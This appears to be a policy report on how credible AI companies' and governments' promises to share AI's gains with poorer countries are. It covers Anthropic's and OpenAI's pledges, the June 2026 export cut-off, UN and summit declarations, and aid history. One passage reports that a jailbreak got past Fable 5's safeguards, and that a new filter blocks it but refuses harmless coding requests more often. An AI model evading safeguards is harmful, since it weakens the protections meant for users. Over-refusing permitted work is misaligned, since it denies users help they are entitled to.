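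Other countries have no seat on the trust. Of its four trustees at the time of the filing, one runs a global health organisation and the other three have worked for or advised the US government or US politicians.

### Anthropic's money

Anthropic has attached specific amounts to its promise, which OpenAI did not do in its Charter. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic says its planned donations total about 20% of its shares. Some of these plans are much firmer commitments than others.

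Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth about $112 billion altogether at the listing price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the recipients or the dates, and most of their shares are locked up for up to a year. They may well intend to keep their pledges. A founder left with 20% of a very large fortune would still be extremely rich and might live almost as comfortably. Founders would also lose little control, since Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote.

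A separate Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion in late November. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, but it doesn't have to. If the starting point is the listing price of $83, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. Unlike a fixed sum, the fund would grow with the company.

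Anthropic also owns the fund outright, so it has so far only moved its shares to another part of the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is a separate charity supervised by attorneys general. Anthropic has not yet published who will run the fund or when it will start to pay out. Employees' gifts can be more binding, because under US law an employee cannot take back shares given to a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity controls. But the charity has no deadline for passing the money on and does not have to send any of it abroad.

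### Who could take a company to court?

Google, which owns the developer Google DeepMind, put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 listing. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it.

| Promise | Who can change it | Who can sue over it | Who gains if it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | Probably nobody | OpenAI's shareholders |
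| OpenAI Foundation's stake and control | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | The attorneys general | Other shareholders |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees together | The trustees, if denied their right to elect directors | The founders, who would control the whole board |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Perhaps its shareholders | Other shareholders |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Each founder | Nobody | That founder |
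| Google's motto | Google | Nobody | Google's shareholders |

None of these arrangements lets a foreign government or citizen sue as a recipient of the gains. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because they would benefit from the company's public purpose or because its conduct affects them. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the different interests, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

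Kenya's government could therefore gain the right to sue Anthropic by buying shares, about 22,800 of them at the late November price of $87.64. But it would be suing as a part-owner, and the directors would have a good defence if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. Even if a judge ruled against them, the judge would have no sum to order them to pay Kenya, because no fixed amount is owed.

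## Offers of access to AI, and the June 2026 cut-off

An offer of access lets the recipient use a leading AI state's or company's models, or host its data centres, on terms that the leader can change. The recipient therefore risks losing what it was promised. If an American company agreed to supply an AI tutor to Kenya's schools and then switched it off, for example, Kenya's government would have a clear grievance. Offers of access suit leaders because the recipient usually pays and the leader keeps the technology.

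### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, which extended its American data-centre project, Stargate, to other countries. A partner country would get a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, help building data centres on its own soil, and a national start-up fund with money from OpenAI and local investors. In return, the partner would invest in the wider Stargate project and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase, all in coordination with the US government.

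The partner is therefore a customer and an investor as well as a recipient. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep supplying it, since OpenAI would lose revenue and probably future investment if it cut the partner off. But the investment also gives the leader leverage over the partner, because if the two fell out, the partner's money would be tied up in data centres in places like Texas, where the US government makes the rules.

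The programme later grew to include cheaper kinds of help. In January 2026 Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the programme for OpenAI, announced new work on education, health, job skills and disaster response in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). The first education partners were Estonia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and an association of Italian universities. None of these countries is among the world's poorest.

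### What became of three data centres

| Country | What OpenAI and its partners announced | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1 gigawatt of computing, with 200 megawatts running in 2026 | Builders completed the first two buildings, meant for 200 megawatts, by December 2026 |
| UK | OpenAI would "explore" using up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later | OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 |
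| Norway | 230 megawatts and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as an early customer | OpenAI never signed a deal; Microsoft will rent more than 30,000 chips from 2027 |

The UAE's project is the furthest along and has the most support from the two governments. The cluster is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which is based on a technology agreement between the two states, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The terms in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* include Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. The National (2025) reported that in December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready in the third quarter of 2026. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the completion of the two buildings in December,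 a little later than expected.

War may change the rest of the plan. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later its armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that planners now want a network of smaller sites, some underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. But the damage to Amazon's data centres shows that a recipient can lose access even if the leader keeps its word, and that hosting a leader's data centre can make the host a target.

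The British and Norwegian projects went differently, and the wording of the original announcements helps to explain why OpenAI could leave easily. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) committed OpenAI only to "explore offtake", meaning that it would consider renting the chips. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the company welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker". Neither phrase obliged it to rent anything.

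When OpenAI paused the British project, it said it would go ahead once regulation and energy costs allowed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) adds that the company was limiting its spending before a planned stock market listing. OpenAI said it was keeping its separate agreement with the British government to bring AI into public services, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*.

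Norway lost OpenAI as a tenant but kept the data center site, because two other companies, Nscale and Aker, had planned to build and own it and could look for a replacement. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion there, took on more capacity after OpenAI failed to reach an agreement. The project is still smaller and later than originally planned. Microsoft's new rental will start in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, and OpenAI's partners had hoped to have 100,000 chips running by then.

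Three projects are too few to prove much, but the one that went ahead was in the country with the most to offer OpenAI. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, and Britain and Norway could not easily offer as much.

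### American and Chinese exports

The US government has its own programme, which President Trump created in July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Under the order, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies can get government loans, loan guarantees and other support.

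These are sales, and the subsidies go to the sellers. The companies must comply with US export controls and with rules on who may use the technology. A country could buy the whole package and build its hospitals' systems around it, and the US government could then change the controls.

For a day, Malaysia seemed to have accepted a comparable Chinese package. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026 and use a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The next day her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using those chips could violate American export rules. A country that chooses Chinese chips may therefore still have to worry about whether the United States will allow it to use them.

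DeepSeek's model is easier to accept, because the company publishes its weights. It released its R1 model in January 2025 under a free licence that lets anyone use, modify or sell it. A government that downloaded the weights would depend on DeepSeek again only for the next version. The company could keep that version private, or the Chinese government could forbid its release.

### The June 2026 cut-off

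In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release to everyone. The organisations were to use it for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* list of friendly countries that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

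On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips or other hardware.

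The government cited national security. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration held that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), described a wider concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries could misuse such systems.

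Anthropic obeyed, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the jailbreak was narrow. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

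Anthropic's later tests support its view that the jailbreak added little danger. Several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

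Access came back in stages, starting in the United States. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved companies and institutions there. Their foreign employees could use it too, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported that about 20 partners got access, each individually approved by the US government. OpenAI said that it was acting at the government's request and planned a wider release within weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government restricted OpenAI's model without the kind of order it sent to Anthropic.

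Lutnick lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The government later dropped its restrictions on OpenAI.

### How allies reacted

European politicians had worried for some time that the United States could turn off technology they relied on, and some called this power a "kill switch". Nolan wrote that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears (*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, added that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

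Others concluded that they needed alternatives. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, reported that the French prime minister was among the allied politicians who called for "sovereign technology". The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warned against playing down the episode and urged European states to get control of their digital dependencies. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, reported that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere stands to gain if governments look for non-American suppliers.

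The European Union's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access. EU officials held talks with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic wanted to serve its European customers but had no power to do so. Even a recipient with good reason to trust a company therefore has to consider whether that company's government will let it keep its promises.

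### Why the order lasted only 18 days

The government says it reversed its decision because Anthropic fixed the problem. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the company agreed to hunt for security problems and fix them, to tell officials about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. If that was the only reason for the reversal, a problem harder to fix might have kept the models offline for months.

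Commercial pressure may also have helped. American businesses had lost access to the models along with everyone else, and DW reported that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order put America's lead in AI at risk. Fortune (2026) quoted a Commerce Department spokesman who described the two weeks of talks as an effort to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". But no official is known to have said that lost business changed the decision.

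There is better evidence that Anthropic was under commercial pressure to make concessions. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would have worried about a government that could turn off the company's products at will. Such pressure gets the models back online by making the company more obedient to its government, so it offers little reassurance to a foreign recipient who fears that government.

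The order in which people regained access also suggests that disruption to Americans mattered more than disruption to allies. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers install such checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American businesses would have less reason to complain.

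Suppose, using invented numbers, that American users lose 20 from a cut-off and American sellers lose 10. The security gain is only 5, because rival models can do much the same things. The government would be 25 better off lifting the cut-off. With nationality checks, American users would lose nothing, so the total loss would fall to 10. If there were also no comparable rival model, the security gain might rise to 15, and the government would then have reason to keep the cut-off for as long as its lead lasted.

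This resembles the Chokepoint World that Winter-Levy and colleagues describe, and they see the June order as an early sign of it. They expect that in such a world allied government agencies might keep some access to the best models, while the public got much less. An equally reasonable view is that June is a poor guide to such a world, because the United States still had close competitors and its companies still wanted foreign customers. The quick reversal is good evidence of how the government behaves under those conditions, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage.

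The harm to recipients was also limited. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. The order would not have affected a hospital that used one of Anthropic's older models. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if the US government cut off AI that an ally's hospitals or power grid needed every day.

### The terms since then

To end the dispute, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and set aside computing power and staff for joint research. These commitments could make another sudden order less likely, because officials would find problems before a model had any users. They would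 also give the government more chances to object before foreigners got access.

The government has promised less in return. In the letter that restored Mythos 5 to American organisations, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved users "at any time". An executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June asked agencies to set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful new models, according to Fortune (2026). Neither document gives foreign customers a right to notice or appeal.

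Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners had to wait for Mythos 5 even after Lutnick lifted the controls. As of 30 June, the company had restored access only to American organisations and was still working with the government on access for the others. The next day it announced that access to Mythos 5 was back, but it did not list the partners or countries that had it.

No foreign government is known to have obtained a guarantee against another cut-off. A state negotiating now could ask for several months' notice, or for the right to keep using an older model while it looked for a replacement. An American company could agree to either, but could keep that promise only as long as US export controls allowed.

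## Summit declarations and United Nations commitments

Governments that cannot get a guarantee of access from the United States can still cite documents it has signed. Since 2023, governments have supported spreading AI's benefits more widely in declarations at four AI summits and in several texts adopted at the United Nations (UN).

### What a declaration commits a government to

A declaration of this kind is a political text. It creates expectations, and a government that acts against it may face embarrassing questions, but no court would hear a claim based on it. Some drafters make this explicit. In the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a text for the 2026 UN climate conference (COP31), the signatories "commit" to work towards making climate-friendly AI "available to all", but they also affirm that the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations".

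A government can legally bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because its leaders had publicly promised to stop and had intended to be bound. A government that declared "we will pay Kenya $1 billion by 2030, and we regard this as a legal obligation" might be bound in the same way, but the people who draft summit declarations avoid such sentences.

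Even a binding promise is hard to enforce against a powerful state. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two countries only if both accept its jurisdiction. China has not accepted its jurisdiction in general, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it for supporting rebels. The court ruled for Nicaragua the next year, but the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply and never paid compensation.

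### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed.

| Declaration | What the signatories did about sharing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Called for cooperation to bridge AI divides between countries | Signed | Did not sign |
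| Paris, 2025 | Affirmed wider access to AI as a priority | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Stated a belief in shared benefits and took note of a voluntary framework on AI resources | Signed | Signed |

Governments at the four summits set no amount or deadline for sharing, required no particular country to provide anything, and appointed no one to check. A government that "welcomes" helpful policies has not agreed to adopt any, and a call for everyone to cooperate does not make anyone in particular responsible for acting.

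The New Delhi declaration has the most signatures of the four. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 countries and international organisations on the day it came out, and Vikaspedia (2026), an Indian government information site, later counted 91. The declaration contains no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026), which probably made it easier to sign.

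But governments sometimes refuse to sign these texts, which suggests they think signing has some consequences. The Trump administration did not sign the Paris statement, and Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi text. The American objections in Paris were mostly about regulation, so they do not show that Washington saw the passages on sharing as a burden.

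### The United Nations

Most UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution that called on governments to help developing countries get fair access to AI. It had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). A Chinese-led resolution in July encouraged governments to do more to build those countries' AI capacity.

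Both resolutions passed by consensus, so the two leading states accepted each other's language. China's resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States did not block the resolution, but it continued to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, including AI. They set a 2030 deadline for some of its goals, such as extending internet access, and planned to review progress in 2027. They also committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular international dialogue about it. On funding, they only asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to suggest "innovative voluntary financing options".

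Member states kept their promises to create institutions. The General Assembly established both bodies by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied for the scientific panel's 40 seats, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The members began their three-year term in February 2026, but by then the United States had come to oppose the panel and had voted against their appointment. The previous US administration had joined the consensus on the Compact less than 18 months earlier, so this is a small example of a type shift.

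The panel can collect evidence on who gains from AI, which would help people judge whether a promise had been kept, but it cannot order anyone to share those gains.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs saw views converging on four points, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and access to technology are "essential". The co-chairs did not say who should invest or how much. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

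The South Centre, which represents many developing countries, argued in its statement to the *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that existing commitments needed "financing & measurable progress". According to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI at the UN's meetings in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo said there that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology from elsewhere. This is a demand to share power, which the summit and UN texts mostly don't address because they focus on training and access.

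### How much money there is

In July 2025, Guterres responded to the request for financing ideas with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would focus on countries with almost no AI capacity and pay for basic computing power, data, skills and a national plan over two to four years. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

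At the New Delhi summit, Guterres set a global target of $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". Split evenly among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, it would come to about $33 million each. The shares that Anthropic has set aside for public benefit are worth roughly 25 times the target, although Anthropic still owns them.

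No government is known to have pledged money to Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI. Voluntary funds can grow large. His model, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. But the accounts of the UN's existing, smaller fund for digital cooperation are less encouraging.

| Period | Paid into the Digital Cooperation Fund |
|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | $1.7 million |
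| 2024 | $5.5 million |
| 2025 | $1.4 million |

These figures come from the *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025 and 2026) by the fund's administrator, the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office. Donors had paid in a total of $8.58 million by the end of 2025. The Digital Cooperation Fund put total commitments at $8.6 million three months later, so donors had paid almost everything they promised. But they had promised very little, about a 350th of what Guterres wants for AI, and part of the money is for other things, such as open-source software and digital public services. The named donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation, but neither the American nor the Chinese government.

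Contributions fell by about three-quarters in the first full year after governments adopted the Compact. The sums are so small that one or two donors can cause such a drop, so it is weak evidence of a general loss of interest. Still, the fund is now seeking donations so that some delegates from developing countries can afford to travel to the Global Dialogue.

The sums announced are much larger. An African summit in Kigali resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of AI investment. The United Nations warned that several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. It also found that even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent schemes.

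Many of the large sums are investments on which someone expects a return. Fortune (2026) described the New Delhi summit as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries in October 2026. The two institutions aim to "mobilise" the money, a word that development banks use for loans and private investment as well as grants. A Kenyan company that borrows $1 million to build an AI service may profit greatly from it, but it must repay the loan.

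Grants have a different weakness, because the donor can change its mind. At the Bletchley summit, Britain announced an £80 million programme for AI in international development, beginning in Africa, with partners including Canada, the Gates Foundation and the US aid agency, USAID. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

Countries sometimes fail to pay even when payment is compulsory. UN members have a legal duty to pay their share of the organisation's regular budget, yet the United States owed about $2 billion to that budget in early 2026. The UN can do little to collect the money. A country that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but that would be a mild penalty for one with a veto in the Security Council.

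### Getting the money before the promise can fail

One of the options that Guterres described deals with this problem directly. Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, gets some of its money through bonds:

- Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years.
- The World Bank sells bonds to investors on the strength of those pledges.
- Gavi receives the money immediately.
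- The donors' later payments go to the investors.

The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Guterres suggested "AI development bonds" along the same lines.

A promise to share the gains of transformative AI would be safer for the recipients if investors bore the risk of default. Suppose a leader pledged $1 billion a year for ten years. At an interest rate of 4%, investors who trusted the pledge would pay about $8.1 billion today for the right to those payments, and the recipients would get that money up front. If the leader stopped paying after three years, the recipients would keep the money and the investors would bear the loss. Investors are also better able than a recipient such as a Kenyan farmer to put pressure on a government that borrows from them.

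But investors can also predict a default. If they expected the leader to stop paying after three years, they would pay only about $2.8 billion for the bonds. The bonds would raise a lot of money only if investors already found the promise credible or somebody else guaranteed it. They work best for a sum that a government can fix today, and nobody knows how large the gains from transformative AI will be, so a bond could not easily deliver a share of them in advance.

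More money could also bring more dependence. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network based in Germany, warned that rich sponsors, particularly technology companies, might use contributions to a global AI fund to buy political influence or privileged access to new markets. Guterres's own proposal includes companies offering cheap services "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools".

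### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than the summit hosts by founding an organisation. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Five more countries, including Vietnam and Togo, signed two weeks later at a ceremony described in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

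The United States and the European Union are not members. According to an analysis from the Hungarian university Ludovika, the United States stayed out because it is hostile to AI regulation, and the EU because its own binding law would be hard to reconcile with the new body.

The agreement is a treaty, so unlike a summit declaration it can create legal duties, but its value to recipients depends on which duties it creates. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes a commitment to the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" and the aim of steering AI "for the benefit of all humanity". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds the objective of increasing access to AI technologies and services. Neither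 account mentions a fund, a scale of contributions, or any duty on China to supply models or chips. If the organisation pursued wider access by holding training courses in Shanghai, a member that had hoped for chips would have no obvious grounds to claim a breach.

China may well provide more than the agreement requires. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South". He would look foolish if its members got nothing. This motive would weaken if China no longer had to compete with the United States for their support.

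Guterres attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Membership would amount to power sharing if members could vote on how China used its most advanced AI, but nothing China has announced about the organisation gives them such a vote.

### Can soft promises harden?

Governments often turn nonbinding declarations into binding agreements. In 1963 the General Assembly declared that countries should explore outer space for the benefit of all mankind. Four years later the United States, the Soviet Union and others put almost the same words into the Outer Space Treaty. UN work on AI has also moved fairly quickly from advice to institutions. IISD (2025), a sustainable development institute, traces the panel and the Dialogue back to an advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023. Both were operating within three years.

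Non-binding texts can be useful before they become law. A finance minister can quote them in negotiations, and they bring together officials who may later draft a treaty. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, regard the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation are closing.

The Outer Space Treaty has bound its members for more than half a century, yet Wiaterek and Snoeij observe that poorer countries remain far behind in using space technology for their own economies. The treaty made shared benefit a legal principle without settling what countries with rockets owed to those without them. A treaty that repeated the New Delhi declaration's belief in shared benefits would have the same gap, and an AI leader could comply with it while sharing almost nothing.

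A declaration can also take the place of action. The host and the signatories get immediate favourable coverage, whereas a transfer would cost them money for years. It is hard to prove that this has happened with AI, because nobody knows what governments would have given without the summits. But after four summits, neither of the two leading states has accepted a duty to pay anything.

None of the summit declarations or General Assembly texts has a rule for what should happen if AI makes one country or company enormously rich. At Bletchley, governments wrote of AI's "transformative opportunities" and warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not address gains on that scale. Nor did they consider whether a signatory would still honor the text if it came to dominate the others and no longer had to fear embarrassment.

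One idea in Guterres's financing report is for large technology platforms to voluntarily donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, an amount that would at least grow with the gains from AI. At the higher rate, $6 trillion of transactions would produce the $3 billion he wants, and if AI made those transactions a hundred times larger, the platforms would give $300 billion. He cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France, which pioneered that charge, legally requires airlines to collect it, while the platforms could stop donating at any time.

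## How rich countries have kept earlier promises of money and technology

Rich countries have promised money and technology to poorer ones for more than half a century, and how well they kept those promises is well documented. None of the donors had a decisive strategic advantage, but most recipients could do little to punish them, so these cases give some idea of what the powerful do when they can break a promise with little consequence.

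### Aid as a share of income

In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted an aid target under which each economically advanced country would "exert its best efforts" to give at least 0.7% of its national product each year by the middle of the decade. The United States never accepted the target, and rich countries as a group have never reached it. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined income. Giving 0.7% would have cost them about $469 billion. Of the 34 donors, only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the target.

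Donors gave about a third of 1% of their income in aid in 1970, and the OECD (2026) puts the figure for 2024 at 0.34%, although income per person in rich countries more than doubled in between. Aid did grow in dollars, and a promised share of income ought to suit people hoping to share in the gains from AI, because the payments should grow with the donor's economy. But donors gave about the same share in 2024 as in 1970, which is evidence against the hope that a leader made rich by AI would give a larger share because it would hardly miss the money. This evidence isn't conclusive, since AI might make a leader a hundred times richer, and that could change attitudes in a way that doubling did not.

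Aid then fell by 23.1% in 2025 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest annual drop on record, even though the donors' economies grew by 1.7% that year. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall, cutting its aid by 56.9% in the first year of a new administration. Recipients of AI promises have to worry about the same kind of change in leadership.

Britain's aid reached the target of 0.7% of national income in 2013, and a 2015 law made meeting it a legal duty. But a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament, and nobody can sue. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5% without repealing the law.

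The target also leaves donors free to decide who gets the money. In 2025 they counted $23 billion spent on refugees inside their own borders as aid. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in aid, including money from EU institutions, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Donors had understandable reasons for helping Ukraine, but a poor country that had planned around a general promise of aid had no claim to any particular part of it.

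### The $100 billion climate goal

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, developed countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut their emissions and adapt to climate change. By the OECD's count, they mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020 and first met the goal in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024.

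Whether rich countries kept this promise depends on what counts as climate finance. The total for 2024 includes $30.5 billion of private money, and loans make up most of the public part, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. The OECD counts climate loans at their full value, although borrowers have to repay them. In its aid statistics, it counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift. Suppose Kenya borrows $100 million for a wind farm on terms that save it $30 million compared with a commercial loan. About $30 million would count as aid, but all $100 million would count towards the climate goal. The charity Oxfam estimated the true value for 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion, counting only the gift portion of loans and marking down projects with little connection to the climate.

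Developed countries can fairly answer that they promised to "mobilise" money from public and private sources and never said it would all be grants. But they chose the sum before anyone had agreed what would count towards it, and donors then supplied much of it in the forms that cost them least. Inflation also made the goal easier to reach. At US prices, $136.7 billion in 2024 bought about as much as $93 billion had in 2009.

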